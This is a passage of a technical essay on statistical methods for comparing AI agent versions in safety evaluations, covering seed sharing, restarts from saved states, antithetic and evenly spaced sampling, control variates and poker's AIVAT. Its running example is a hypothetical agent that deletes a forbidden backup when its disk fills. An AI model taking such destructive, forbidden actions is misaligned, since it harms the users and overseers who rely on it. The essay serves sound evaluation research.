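On short tasks, the fixed rows increased the average time by 0.5% to 0.8% in PyTorch and by 5.4% to 6.9% in vLLM. With rows 4,096 tokens wide, the increase was 9% to 12%, and on one group of code-editing requests it was 43.5%. Agents often work with much longer texts. Qi and colleagues tested only greedy decoding, although they expect the design to work with seeded sampling.

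Reproducible serving that makes each run take c times as long saves compute time overall only if it reduces the number of pairs needed by more than 1 − 1/c, compared with seed sharing on an ordinary server. At the 42-to-26 ratio in Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, the reduction would have to exceed 38%. At Detent's speeds for seeded sampling, it would have to exceed 8% to 16%.

Reproducible serving removes rounding noise, so a model can repeat a run exactly. This will help little when comparing versions before and after a large update, because their probabilities differ and their outputs will diverge anyway. Reproducible serving helps most when the versions are nearly identical or when the evaluator wants to replay a particular run.

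### Closed services and different vocabularies

Many companies offer their models only through an online service, where the evaluator can't choose the kernels, control the batch or supply random numbers for each token. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one of their three models, Devstral-2, through Mistral's hosted service. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.7 points between passes at temperature 0, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 points at its usual setting of 0.2. With hosted models, the evaluator can still share scenarios and simulated events, which lie outside the model.

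Two models may have different vocabularies, even when the evaluator controls both. Standard software for Gumbel-max sampling assigns each token a random number based on the token's position in the vocabulary. If "delete" is token 5,000 in one model and token 8,000 in the other, the same seed gives it unrelated numbers in the two models. The comparison remains valid, but sharing the seed has almost no benefit.

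The evaluator can do somewhat better by computing each random number from the token's spelling, so that "delete" gets the same number in both models. But if one model writes a word as a single token and the other uses two, the same step number refers to different places in the text after that word. Matching by the text so far instead of the step number would realign the models, provided that both have written exactly the same characters.

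### Restarting from a saved state

Because coupling works best over short stretches of text, an evaluator could start the comparison shortly before a decision. The old version runs until it faces the choice of interest, such as what to do about a full disk when it can see a large backup. The evaluator saves the full state at that point, and both versions continue from it with the same random numbers. They start from identical text and have only a short stretch in which to diverge before the decision.

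The saved state has to include more than the conversation. Hydari and Iqbal also count the agent's goal, its memory and retrieved documents, its available tools, and the condition of its environment, such as files, databases and the time. For outside services, they suggest using recorded tool results or simulated replacements.

Restarting can save a lot of computing. Suppose the old version reaches the full-disk decision in 25% of runs and deletes the backup in 20% of those, for an overall violation rate of 5%. If the new version reaches the decision equally often but deletes the backup 28% of the time, its overall rate is 7%. Without pairing, detecting the change from 20% to 28% takes 444 short continuations per arm, while detecting the change from 5% to 7% takes 2,210 complete runs per arm. But collecting 444 such decisions from the old version would take about 1,780 complete runs, so the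 savings depend on having old runs on file or continuing several times from each saved state. In the second case, the evaluator has to treat continuations from the same state as a cluster.

Restarting also changes the estimand, the exact quantity that the evaluation sets out to estimate. Complete runs measure how often each version breaks the rule when it works from the beginning. Restarted runs measure how often each version breaks the rule in situations that the old version reached. Write π(s) for the chance that a version reaches state s, and r(s) for the chance that it then breaks the rule. If each run reaches at most one such state, and violations happen nowhere else, the change in the violation rate has two parts:

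Σ π_old(s) × [r_new(s) − r_old(s)] + Σ [π_new(s) − π_old(s)] × r_new(s)

Restarting from the old version's states measures only the first sum. The second reflects changes in where the agent ends up. Three imaginary updates, all of which raise the violation rate from 5% to 7%, show how much this can matter:

| Version | Reaches the decision | Deletes the backup once there | Overall violation rate | Increase seen after restarting |
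|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 25% | 20% | 5% | |
| Update A | 25% | 28% | 7% | 8 points |
| Update B | 35% | 20% | 7% | none |
| Update C | 14% | 50% | 7% | 30 points |

Update B fills the disk more often but is no more likely to delete backups once the disk is full, so a restarted test would completely miss the increase in deletions. Update C usually avoids filling the disk but behaves much worse when it does. Multiplying its 30-point increase by the 25% rate at which the old version fills the disk would suggest that the overall deletion rate had risen by 7.5 points instead of 2.

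An evaluator can recover the missing part by also running both versions from the beginning and counting how often each one reaches the decision. This may take fewer runs than counting violations because reaching the decision is more common. Detecting Update B's change from 25% to 35% takes 326 complete runs per arm without pairing. Runs used only for this count can stop once they reach the decision.

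The rule for choosing restart points must not depend on what happened next. If the evaluator saves only states from which the old version went on to delete a backup, many of those deletions will have happened by chance. The old version would delete the backup less often when restarted from those states, so even an identical new version would look like an improvement over the original runs. A rule such as "the first moment when the disk is full and a backup is visible" avoids this.

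The new version still has to continue from text that the old version wrote, so it might follow a plan it would never have made, or behave more cautiously because the earlier reasoning is unlike its own. To check for this, the evaluator can also save states from the new version's complete runs and restart both versions from those. If the difference between the versions depends heavily on which one wrote the beginning, the restarted test is a poor guide to how the new version behaves in its own complete runs.

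## Antithetic and evenly spaced samples from one model

Common random numbers make two arms err in the same direction, so much of the error cancels in their difference. When averaging repeated runs of a single arm, the evaluator instead wants a run that errs high to be followed by one that errs low, so that the average stays close to the true rate.

### Opposite draws

The classical way to get this effect is with antithetic variates. The simulator draws a number U between 0 and 1 for one run and uses 1 − U for the same purpose in another. Since 1 − U is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, each run on its own is still an ordinary sample. If X and X′ are the two outcomes, each with variance σ², then

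Var((X + X′)/2) = ½[σ² + Cov(X, X′)]

Two independent runs would give σ²/2, so the pair helps only when the covariance is negative. (Some papers use the word differently. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) gives the name "antithetic sampling" to sharing random samples between two models, which is a form of common random numbers.)

Kleijnen, Ridder and Rubinstein (2010) state in *Variance Reduction Techniques in Monte Carlo Methods* that the covariance is negative when the simulator turns its random numbers into inputs by inverse-transform sampling and the outcome is monotone in those inputs. A lemma in *Variance-reduced sampling importance resampling* (2024) extends this to any number of independent draws. If the outcome is monotone in each of them, replacing every U with 1 − U can't produce a positive covariance.

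Long simulations can therefore benefit from antithetic sampling. *Variance Reduction by Antithetic Variates in GI/G/1 Queuing Simulations* proves that, for a queue with one server, two antithetic runs of n observations each give a lower variance than one run of 2n. This holds even if the simulation uses thousands of draws, because waiting times are monotone in each of them.

Token draws lack this property, and a bad token order can increase the variance. Suppose a model's vocabulary lists "delete" first and "remove" last, each with a probability of 2.5%. Draws below 0.025 and above 0.975 then both break the rule. Whenever U breaks the rule, 1 − U does too, so the second run repeats the first one's result and the variance is twice that of two independent runs.

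The possible gain is much smaller. Suppose a single draw U decides the whole run, and the agent deletes a forbidden file whenever U is above 0.95. U and 1 − U can't both be above 0.95, so the covariance between the two outcomes is 0 − 0.05², or −0.0025. Dividing by the outcome's variance of 0.0475 gives a correlation of −0.053, so antithetic pairs cut the variance of the estimated violation rate by about 5%. At a 7% violation rate, they cut it by 7.5%. No other way of pairing two runs could do better, because antithetic pairs already never contain two violations.

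*A farewell to the use of antithetic variates in Monte Carlo simulation* (2009) interprets the method as only balancing the averages of the inputs, since U and 1 − U always average one half. This balance removes a lot of luck from an outcome that rises steadily with U, but it does little to control whether either number lands in the top 5%.

The 5% figure assumes that every scenario has the same violation rate. In a scenario with a violation rate a of at most one half, the largest possible reduction is a/(1 − a), which is 25% when a is 20%. With the variances assumed for the file-deletion example, ideal antithetic pairs would cut the within-scenario noise by about a third. An evaluator who runs each version twice per scenario would then need about 630 scenarios instead of 920, provided that one draw decides each run and no scenario has a rate above 50%.

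### Twenty evenly spaced points

Larger groups of runs can offset one another much better than pairs. The simulator draws one random shift, Δ, and gives run i the number

U(i) = (i/20 + Δ) mod 1, for i = 0 to 19

where "mod 1" means that numbers above 1 wrap around to the start. Each number on its own is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but any stretch of length 0.05 now contains exactly one of the twenty. An agent that deletes a file on draws above 0.95 will do so in exactly one run out of 20, whatever the shift.

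At a 7% rate, the expected number of violations in twenty runs is 1.4, so one run breaks the rule for 60% of shifts and two do for the other 40%. The variance of the count is 0.24, compared with 1.30 for twenty independent runs. With k points and a violation rate of p, the variance is f(1 − f), where f is the fractional part of kp. The table shows the reduction in variance.

| Violation rate | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
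|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 19% |
| 5% | 5% | 21% | 47% | 100% |
| 7% | 8% | 30% | 68% | 82% |

The rarer the behavior, the more runs must share one set of evenly spaced points before the method reduces variance much. All these figures also assume that one random draw determines each run's outcome and that the values producing violations form a single interval.

### One number for a whole response

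A language model makes a separate draw for every token, so it isn't obvious how to space whole responses evenly. Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Arithmetic Sampling*, solved this by borrowing from data compression, where an arithmetic code represents an entire message as one number. Their sampler works as follows:

1. It draws one number between 0 and 1, called the code.
2. It uses the code to pick the first token by inverse-transform sampling.
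3. It divides that token's stretch among the possible second tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, and picks the one whose smaller stretch contains the code.
4. It keeps dividing in this way until the response ends.

In the earlier example with three tokens, the old version's stretch for "delete" runs from 0.90 to 1. Suppose the next word is "logs" or "backup" with equal chance. Then "delete logs" runs from 0.90 to 0.95 and "delete backup" from 0.95 to 1, so a code of 0.97 gives "delete backup". Each of these stretches is 0.05 wide, which is the probability of the whole phrase (10% × 50%).

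Responses with the same opening lie next to each other on the line, so codes that are far apart tend to give responses that differ early. The random shift is still necessary. In an example from Vilnis and colleagues, a model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so a single code fixed at 0.5 would always give A.

The shift makes each response an ordinary sample from the model, so the average score is unbiased. Vilnis and colleagues space N codes 1/(N + 1) apart, which leaves one gap of double width. With 20 codes, a response with a 5% probability can therefore appear twice or not at all, and the variance of its count is about 0.09. Spacing the codes 1/N apart reduces this variance to zero.

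They tested the sampler on T5-base, a small model they had trained further for translation and news summaries. For a given source text, they estimated the average score of the model's outputs, measured by overlap with a reference text. They repeated each estimate 100 times and averaged the results over 100 texts. The standard deviation of the estimates was always lower than with independent samples, and about half as large from around 16 samples on. Half the standard deviation is a quarter of the variance, so an estimate from 16 coded samples was about as precise as one from 64 independent samples.

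That is a large saving, but the outputs were short and had graded scores. The gain was also most noticeable at low temperatures, where a few outputs have most of the probability.

### What a long run loses

In a long run, the codes that lead to a violation fall in separate intervals. The agent in the earlier example fills its disk in 25% of runs and deletes the backup in 20% of those. If the agent's first words determine whether the disk fills up, and the codes from 0.75 to 1 lead to a full disk, then twenty evenly spaced codes always put exactly five runs in that interval.

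But whether each of those five runs deletes the backup depends on thousands of later tokens. The codes that lead to deletion are scattered through the stretch in intervals much narrower than the 0.05 spacing between the runs' codes, so the five runs behave almost as if they were independent. The variance of the number of deletions is then 5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.80, compared with 0.95 for twenty independent runs, which is a reduction of 16% instead of 100%.

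The even spacing stops having an effect early in each run. Once the text so far has a probability below 5%, at most one of the twenty codes can produce it, so there are no longer multiple samples to spread across its continuations. In the SWE-Bench Verified attempts described earlier, ordinary runs typically diverged within ten tokens, so twenty evenly spaced codes would probably do little more than vary the first sentence of the agent's reasoning.

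The code also runs out of digits, because a standard double-precision number holds about 53 binary digits and every uncertain token uses some of them. If tokens use half a digit each on average, rounding errors start to determine the response after about 100 tokens, so the software would have to switch to fresh random numbers by then. The code covers only the model's tokens, so the evaluator would have to space the random events in the simulated world separately.

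Antithetic pairs lose their effect in a similar way. Once U and 1 − U produce different first tokens, the later draws apply to different texts, so paired draws need not have opposite effects.

Restarting from a saved state helps here too, because it brings the decision closer to the start of sampling. If the first few tokens after the full-disk state determine whether the agent deletes the backup, evenly spaced codes could work well.

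### Later uses

Later work has mostly used evenly spaced codes to get better or more varied answers. Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024), in *Quasi-Random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, drew 40 solutions to each GSM8K math problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy was 4.75 points higher with arithmetic sampling than with ordinary sampling for Gemma-7B, and 3.25 points higher for Llama-2-7B.

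Each solution is still an ordinary sample, so the model's average accuracy on single attempts can't change. The accuracy of the majority vote changed because it depends on how the 40 solutions relate to one another, but that isn't evidence of more precise evaluation. If an evaluator used a new sampler to test a product that works by majority vote, the result would describe a different product. Amballa and colleagues report a smaller spread with arithmetic sampling in their translation tests, but there too the system picked one output from many.

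*QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studied pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On four kinds of puzzle, evenly spaced codes needed 25% to 47% fewer samples than independent sampling to reach the same pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, no sampler that leaves the model's distribution unchanged can achieve a pass@k higher than kp or 1, whichever is smaller. The evenly spaced codes often came close to that limit.

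Evenly spaced sampling could be valuable to a safety team that wants to find one example of a violation. At a 5% violation rate, twenty independent runs contain at least one violation 64% of the time, and ideally spaced runs always do. The method is less useful for measuring a rate. When kp is below 1, reaching the limit means that no two attempts succeed together, which also makes the estimated success rate less variable, but Li, Zhan and colleagues measured only the chance of at least one success. The usual pass@k formula assumes independent samples, so they had to replace it, using the fact that taking every second code from an evenly spaced set gives another evenly spaced set.

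Their responses were at most 32 or 280 tokens long, depending on the puzzle, and their largest model had 2 billion parameters. They leave long chains of reasoning to future work.

In *DecompressionLM*, a study closer to evaluation, Hong and You (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to list legal concepts and counted the distinct ones in 2,048 responses. They repeated this eight times with differently shifted codes. With responses of up to 32 tokens, the count had a standard deviation of 24.1 across the repeats, compared with 16.0 for ordinary sampling. Eight repeats are too few to show that the codes made the count more variable, but they show no improvement. The lists from different repeats did overlap slightly more than with ordinary sampling.

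Even perfect spacing removes only the noise between repeated runs, so it can't do better than unlimited repeats. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured that limit on code-writing problems. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% compared with one run per problem, because most problems gave the same result on all five runs. That limit applies to one model's score. In the paired file-deletion comparison, within-scenario noise makes up 98% of the variance, so a spacing method that worked there could remove far more variance.

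### Combining opposite draws with shared ones

Using antithetic pairs within each arm can conflict with using the same random numbers across arms. *Antithetic Variates, Multivariate Dependence and Simulation of Stochastic Systems* proves that, under certain conditions, antithetic numbers are best for estimating a sum of two responses and common random numbers are best for estimating a difference. Comparing two averages involves both, because each average is built from a sum and the comparison is a difference.

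Let A and A′ be the old version's outcomes with U and 1 − U, and B and B′ the new version's. The estimated difference is the average of B and B′ minus the average of A and A′. Its variance is

½[Var(A) + Var(B) + Cov(A, A′) + Cov(B, B′) − 2Cov(A, B) − 2Cov(A, B′)]

The covariances within each arm are negative when antithetic pairs work, and Cov(A, B) is positive when sharing works. Both reduce the variance, but the last term can increase it. If B rises and falls with A, and B′ moves opposite to B, then A and B′ are negatively correlated, and subtracting their negative covariance adds variance.

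In the file-deletion example, suppose again that one draw decides each run, and that a violation occurs when the draw is above 0.95 for the old version or above 0.93 for the new one. Inside the brackets, the antithetic pairs subtract 0.0074 and the cross term adds back 0.0070, which cancels almost all of the small gain.

With more common behaviors, the cross term can substantially increase the variance of the estimated difference. Suppose the old version shows a behavior when the draw U is above 0.6 and the new one when U is above 0.4. The versions differ only when U is between 0.4 and 0.6, and whenever U is in that range, so is 1 − U. The second pair of runs therefore always gives the same difference as the first. The table gives the variance of the estimated difference with two runs per arm.

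| Method | Rates of 5% and 7% | Rates of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.0563 | 0.24 |
| Antithetic pairs only | 0.0526 | 0.08 |
| Common random numbers only | 0.0098 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.0096 | 0.16 |

Kleijnen's 1975 paper, *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation*, reached the same conclusion from calculations on very simple systems and simulations of queues. It proposes starting with pilot runs of both systems to estimate whether antithetic variates, common random numbers, or both together give the lowest variance, then dividing the remaining computer time between the systems accordingly. For experiments with many configurations, Kleijnen and colleagues describe Schruben and Margolin's later strategy, which uses common random numbers in some blocks of configurations and antithetic numbers in others.

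A pilot of 100 pairs is too small to reliably detect an antithetic effect when violations are rare. At a 5% violation rate, the estimated covariance has a standard error of about 0.005, twice the size of the best possible antithetic effect. The same pilot could easily detect successful sharing between arms, where the covariance can be as high as 0.0465. For rare violations, it therefore makes sense to use the pilot to test common random numbers and leave out antithetic pairs. If the evaluator uses antithetic pairs, each pair counts as one observation, as in *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models* (2025), which calculates its confidence intervals from pair averages.

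## Control variates: subtracting luck that can be measured

An evaluator can apply control variates after the runs have finished, whereas common random numbers and antithetic variates require arranging the random draws beforehand. For each run, the evaluator measures some element of luck whose long-run average is already known, then subtracts the part of the outcome explained by how far that measurement was from the average.

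Suppose the simulator gives the agent a disk fault with 10% probability. The old version deletes the forbidden backup in half of the runs with a fault and in none of the others, so its true violation rate is 5%. In 500 runs the evaluator expects 50 faults, but there are 62, and 31 of those runs end in a deletion, which gives a raw violation rate of 6.2%. The fault rate was 12.4% instead of the expected 10%, and each fault adds half a violation on average, so the evaluator subtracts half of the 2.4-point difference, or 1.2 points, and reports 5.0%.

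### The best adjustment

Let A be the outcome of a run, C the control (here 1 if there was a fault and 0 if not), and μ the known average of C. The adjusted outcome is

A − c(C − μ)

Because C − μ averages zero, the adjustment leaves the expected result unchanged for any fixed coefficient c. It does change the variance:

Var(adjusted) = Var(A) + c²Var(C) − 2c Cov(A, C)

This is a parabola in c. Setting its slope to zero gives the best coefficient, Cov(A, C)/Var(C), which is also the slope of a regression line of A on C. Substituting it back gives

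Var(adjusted) = (1 − ρ²) × Var(A)

where ρ is the correlation between the outcome and the control. A correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by 81%. If both arms had controls that good, the 2,210 independent runs per arm in the file-deletion comparison would fall to about 1,660 or 420. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter, because c can be negative.

High correlations are hard to get when violations are rare. The disk fault has a correlation of 0.69 with deletion, which cuts the variance by 47%, but only because deletion never happens without a fault. Suppose instead that a colleague emails a warning in half of the runs, and that the agent deletes the backup in 2% of runs with the warning and 8% of runs without it. The warning reduces the deletion rate by three quarters, yet its correlation with deletion is only −0.14, and subtracting it cuts the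 variance by about 2%. Most of the remaining variance comes from the agent acting differently in runs with the same warning status.

Control variates also overlap with common random numbers. Suppose the new version deletes the backup in 70% of runs with a fault, for an overall rate of 7%, and nothing else differs between scenarios.

| Design | Variance of the difference | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
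| Independent faults, no adjustment | 0.1126 | 2,210 |
| Same faults in both arms | 0.0496 | 973 |
| Independent faults, control variate in each arm | 0.0460 | 903 |
| Same faults and a control variate | 0.0460 | 903 |

Both methods remove the effect of chance differences in how often the fault occurs, so combining them does not reduce that effect further. An evaluator who controls the simulator could do equally well by scheduling exactly 50 faults in every 500 runs. Control variates are more useful when there are too many kinds of event to balance, or when the old version's runs have already been recorded and cannot be matched.

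The control has to be something the agent cannot influence. The imaginary Update B fills the disk in 35% of runs instead of 25% and deletes the backup in 20% of those, so the violation rate rises from 5% to 7%. If the evaluator used "the disk filled up" as a control with an average of 25%, the adjustment would subtract 0.2 × 10 = 2 points from the new version's rate and bring it back to 5%. The evaluator would be subtracting the extra full disks as bad luck, even though the update caused them.

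### Estimating the coefficient

Evaluators rarely know the best coefficient in advance, so they usually estimate it from the same runs. This slightly biases the adjusted result, because an unusual batch of runs affects both the coefficient and the luck it multiplies. The bias shrinks in proportion to the number of runs, while the standard error shrinks only with the square root of that number, so the bias soon becomes negligible by comparison.

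Estimating the coefficient also reduces precision somewhat. In the disk example, it adds about 2% to the adjusted variance with 500 runs and about 9% with 100, because 100 runs contain only about ten faults. The increase grows with the number of controls. If outcomes follow a bell curve, estimating q coefficients from n runs multiplies the variance by (n − 2)/(n − q − 2). With 20 controls and 100 runs, this adds 26%, so the controls must together explain at least a fifth of the variance to offset it. The increase can be larger for rare yes-or-no outcomes.

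A rough coefficient is usually good enough. Half the best value still gives three-quarters of the possible variance reduction, though twice the best value gives none and anything larger increases the variance. An evaluator with pilot runs can therefore estimate the coefficient from them and avoid the bias.

### When the control's average is also an estimate

Some useful controls have no known average. An automatic judge's verdict on a run may correlate well with a careful human verdict, but nobody knows in advance how often the judge will report a violation. If its verdicts are cheap, the evaluator can estimate that average from a larger set of runs. Suppose the judge scores all N runs and people label n of them, chosen at random. The variance of the adjusted estimate is then

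[Var(A)/n] × [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

With 500 human labels, 5,000 automatic verdicts and a correlation of 0.7, the second bracket is 1 − 0.49 × 0.9, or 0.559. The variance falls by about 44%, compared with 49% if the judge's average were known exactly. The 500 labels give the same precision as about 894 labels without the judge. With only 1,000 automatic verdicts, the variance would fall by about 25%.

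At a violation rate of 5%, a judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 3.5% of clean runs has a correlation of 0.7 with the truth. Used alone, it would give a violation rate of 7.8%. The adjustment removes this error because the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the labeled runs as on the others.

*Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) calls this approach Control Variates Evaluation. The paper applies it to how often people prefer one model's replies to another's, using two public human preference datasets, Chatbot Arena and MT Bench. The share of human labels saved is ρ², which an evaluator can estimate from a small labeled sample before deciding whether to use the method.

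| Automatic judge | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Labels saved, MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, further trained | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, further trained | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

The further training used human preferences about other models' replies, so the improvement carried over to models the judge had not seen. Even the best result corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5. People often disagree about which of two replies is better, and a judge might do better on a factual question such as whether a file was deleted.

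For each pair of models, Zhou and colleagues measured error against the average human label over the whole collection. The judge had scored every item in it, so the judge's average was known exactly and the full ρ² applied. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new prompts has to multiply ρ² by 1 − n/N.

This method makes scoring cheaper but doesn't reduce the cost of the runs, as with skipping the judge when two responses are identical. The 44% reduction above requires 5,000 runs. An evaluator who can afford only 500 and labels them all has no unlabeled runs for estimating the judge's average. Labeling 500 of 5,000 runs costs less than making 894 runs and labeling them all only if a human label costs more than about ten times as much as a run. That may be true for short replies that need an expert reader, but it is less likely for agents that work for hours.

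### Asking the model to compare other answers

*Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a control variate from the tested model's own comparisons of other models' work. Besides answering each question, the model reads two solutions written by other models and picks the better one. A predictor then estimates the chance that the model's own answer is correct, once from the question and this comparison, and once from the question alone. The control variate is the difference between the two estimates. Because the second estimate is the average of the first over many repeated comparisons, this difference averages zero by construction.

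In their main experiments, Dong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the predictor and made 11 comparisons per question. They estimated each model's accuracy on a full benchmark from a subset of its questions. With 50 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the adjusted estimate was closer to the full-benchmark accuracy than the raw one for all ten models. With 15 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it was closer for eight of ten. They also tested one answer plus 11 comparisons per question against answering each question 12 times, and the first approach was more accurate for four of five models on GPQA Diamond.

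Dong and colleagues prove that the method reduces variance only if the comparison carries information about the answer beyond what the question provides. If the model answers and compares in separate calls, the two results are as independent as two separate runs of one scenario, and the expected gain is zero. This undercuts their argument that the comparison is informative because the same model produces both. The reported improvements might be luck, since all ten models were scored on the same small subsets and shared whatever was unusual about those questions. A test over many random subsets would show whether the improvements are real.

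The method is meant for benchmarks with few questions and few reference answers. It adds model calls, so it would not lower the cost of an agent test with expensive runs. A control can reduce the noise within a scenario only if it measures luck that affected the run itself.

### Subtracting the luck of the cards

Poker researchers have such a control. In a 2015 match of 80,000 hands, a program called Claudico lost to professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of winnings). That is a huge margin, but luck affects poker so much that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to subtract much of this luck, and evaluators now use it for language-model agents.

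AIVAT needs a value function, a rule that estimates the final result from any point in the game. Whenever chance picks one of several branches with known probabilities, the evaluator computes

luck = value of the branch that occurred − average value of all branches

and subtracts it from the final result. The average weights each branch by its probability.

In a simple game, the player is equally likely to get a good card or a bad one. The value function assigns 50 chips to the good card and −50 to the bad one, so the average is zero. If the player gets the good card and wins 40 chips, subtracting the card's value gives an adjusted result of −10. If the same player gets the bad card and loses 55, the adjusted result is −5. The raw results differ by 95 chips but the adjusted ones by only 5, and both adjusted results suggest that the player did slightly worse than expected with the card dealt.

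The same calculation works for an agent. Suppose the simulator sends a colleague's warning with probability 30% and a newsletter with probability 70%. A predictor estimates a 2% chance of a later deletion after the warning and a 12% chance after the newsletter, for an average of 9%. The newsletter therefore counts as 3 percentage points of bad luck, and the warning as 7 percentage points of good luck.

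| Email | Luck | Adjusted score if the agent deletes | Adjusted score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter (70%) | +0.03 | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Warning (30%) | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.07 |

The average luck is 0.7 × 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.07, which is zero. It would still be zero if the predictor swapped its predictions for the two emails, because deviations from an average always average zero. A bad value function therefore can't bias the result, although it can increase the variance. Even a perfect one removes less than 3% of the variance here, because a deletion remains unlikely after either email.

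When the evaluator knows the probabilities behind one player's choices, AIVAT treats those choices like dealt cards too, subtracting how much better the chosen action was than the average action. It also averages over the private cards that player could have held, since the opponent couldn't see them and would have acted the same way.

### How much it saves in poker

Burch and colleagues tested each step on one million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a weak program played against itself.

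| Correction | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.96 | 100% |
| Cards only | 21.29 | 67% |
| Cards, plus averaging over private cards and game-ending choices | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

Correcting for the cards alone reduces the number of hands needed by a third. The tenfold reduction also requires knowing one player's strategy. How much AIVAT helps also depends on the quality of the value function. In a much smaller poker game, where Burch and colleagues could compute almost exact values, AIVAT removed about 99.9% of the standard deviation. When one player called or raised at random, which the value function didn't account for, it removed between 48% and 75%.

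*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) used AIVAT to test language models against a superhuman poker program whose strategy the evaluator knows. Each model played 5,000 hands. Judging by chips alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both appeared to beat the program, winning 29 and 20.9 big blinds per 100 hands. After adjusting for luck, their results were losses of 17.8 and 20.4.

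Provost and colleagues report needing a tenth as many hands, the same saving as in the original paper. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same benchmark two months later and reported a roughly thirtyfold reduction in variance, which makes 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 raw ones. At their prices, 150,000 hands would cost $10,500 to $45,000 per configuration.

GPT-5.4's results fit a thirtyfold reduction better than a tenfold one. With a tenfold reduction, its raw average would have a standard error of about 12 big blinds per 100 hands, and the 47-point gap between its raw and adjusted results would be extremely unlikely. The gap would still be unusual with a thirtyfold reduction, which implies a standard error of about 20. The factor probably also varies between models. After the same number of hands, GPT-4's adjusted average had a standard deviation about four times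 that of GPT-5.3, either because GPT-4 played more wildly or because the value function described its play less well.

### Known probabilities in an office

Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that AIVAT works for any game, not just poker. To apply it to an agent in a simulated office or code repository, an evaluator needs events with known probabilities and a value function that can score the branches that didn't occur.

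The evaluator sets the probabilities of the simulator's own events, such as emails, outages and timeouts, and so knows them. The evaluator also knows the probabilities of a simulated user's decisions if the simulator draws those decisions separately from the wording. When the evaluator runs the user model or the tested agent directly, the software also computes the probability of every token. Nobody knows how likely a live website or outside service was to respond differently.

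The evaluator could estimate the value function by training a predictor on earlier runs, or by giving a language model the transcript so far and asking how likely a violation is. The evaluator also has to run the predictor on each alternative, such as the same transcript with a newsletter in place of the warning. An event with a few branches needs only a few short calls, which take little compute compared with a long run.

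Correcting for the simulator's events can remove only the noise that those events cause. Giving the arms the same events removes that noise without a value function, as long as the update's effect doesn't depend on the events. AIVAT's advantage is that it also works when the arms can't share events.

The agent's own sampling is probably the larger source of noise. An evaluator who runs the model can, in principle, treat every token like a dealt card. But the value function would have to estimate how each plausible next token changes the chance of a violation hundreds of steps later, and most tokens barely change it. A poker hand has only a few decisions, whose consequences are much easier to calculate. The tenfold and thirtyfold savings are therefore a poor guide to what the method would save on office or coding tasks.

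### Using the probability of a decision

If the violation depends on a single choice, the evaluator doesn't need a value function. The evaluator records the probability the model gave to the violation, instead of sampling the choice and recording 1 or 0. Burch and colleagues describe a similar step for choices that end a poker hand. When a player's strategy is known, the evaluator can count the result of folding even if the player called.

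Suppose the old version reaches the full-disk decision in 25% of runs and gives deletion a probability of 20% each time. The recorded score is 0.20 in a quarter of runs and 0 in the rest. Its average is still 0.05, but its variance is 0.0075 instead of 0.0475. If the new version gives deletion a probability of 28%, the evaluator needs about 436 runs per arm instead of 2,210. The remaining variance arises because only some runs reach the decision.

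If the agent could still delete the backup later, the evaluator makes the run continue as though the agent had declined, and records

p + (1 − p) × later outcome

where p is the probability of deletion at this decision, and the later outcome is 1 if the agent deletes the backup after all. The average is the same as with ordinary sampling.

Recording the command's probability helps much less with models that reason before acting, because the reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time the model writes the command. Suppose that in a fifth of the runs that reach the decision, the reasoning ends in favor of deletion, and the command then has a probability of 98%. In the other runs, its probability is 0.5%. The average is again 20%, but recording these probabilities cuts the variance of the score by only about 4%. It would be more useful to know the probability of deletion before the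 reasoning starts. This can't be read from any single token, but the evaluator can estimate it by restarting several times from the saved state.

Recording the right probability is also difficult in practice. An agent can delete a file with several different commands, and the recorded probability has to cover all of them. Forcing a yes-or-no answer would solve this, but it could change the behavior. The probability must also reflect the temperature and any other sampling settings used in the test. Many online services return probabilities for only a few top tokens, or for none.

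### Why the value function must come first

AIVAT is unbiased with any value function, however bad, as long as nobody chose the function by looking at the runs it corrects. Kim and Sandholm (2026) show what happens when this condition is broken in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. They took 10,000 published hands from a match between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals, and used gradient descent, a step-by-step optimization method, to adjust the value of every situation that came up in those hands.

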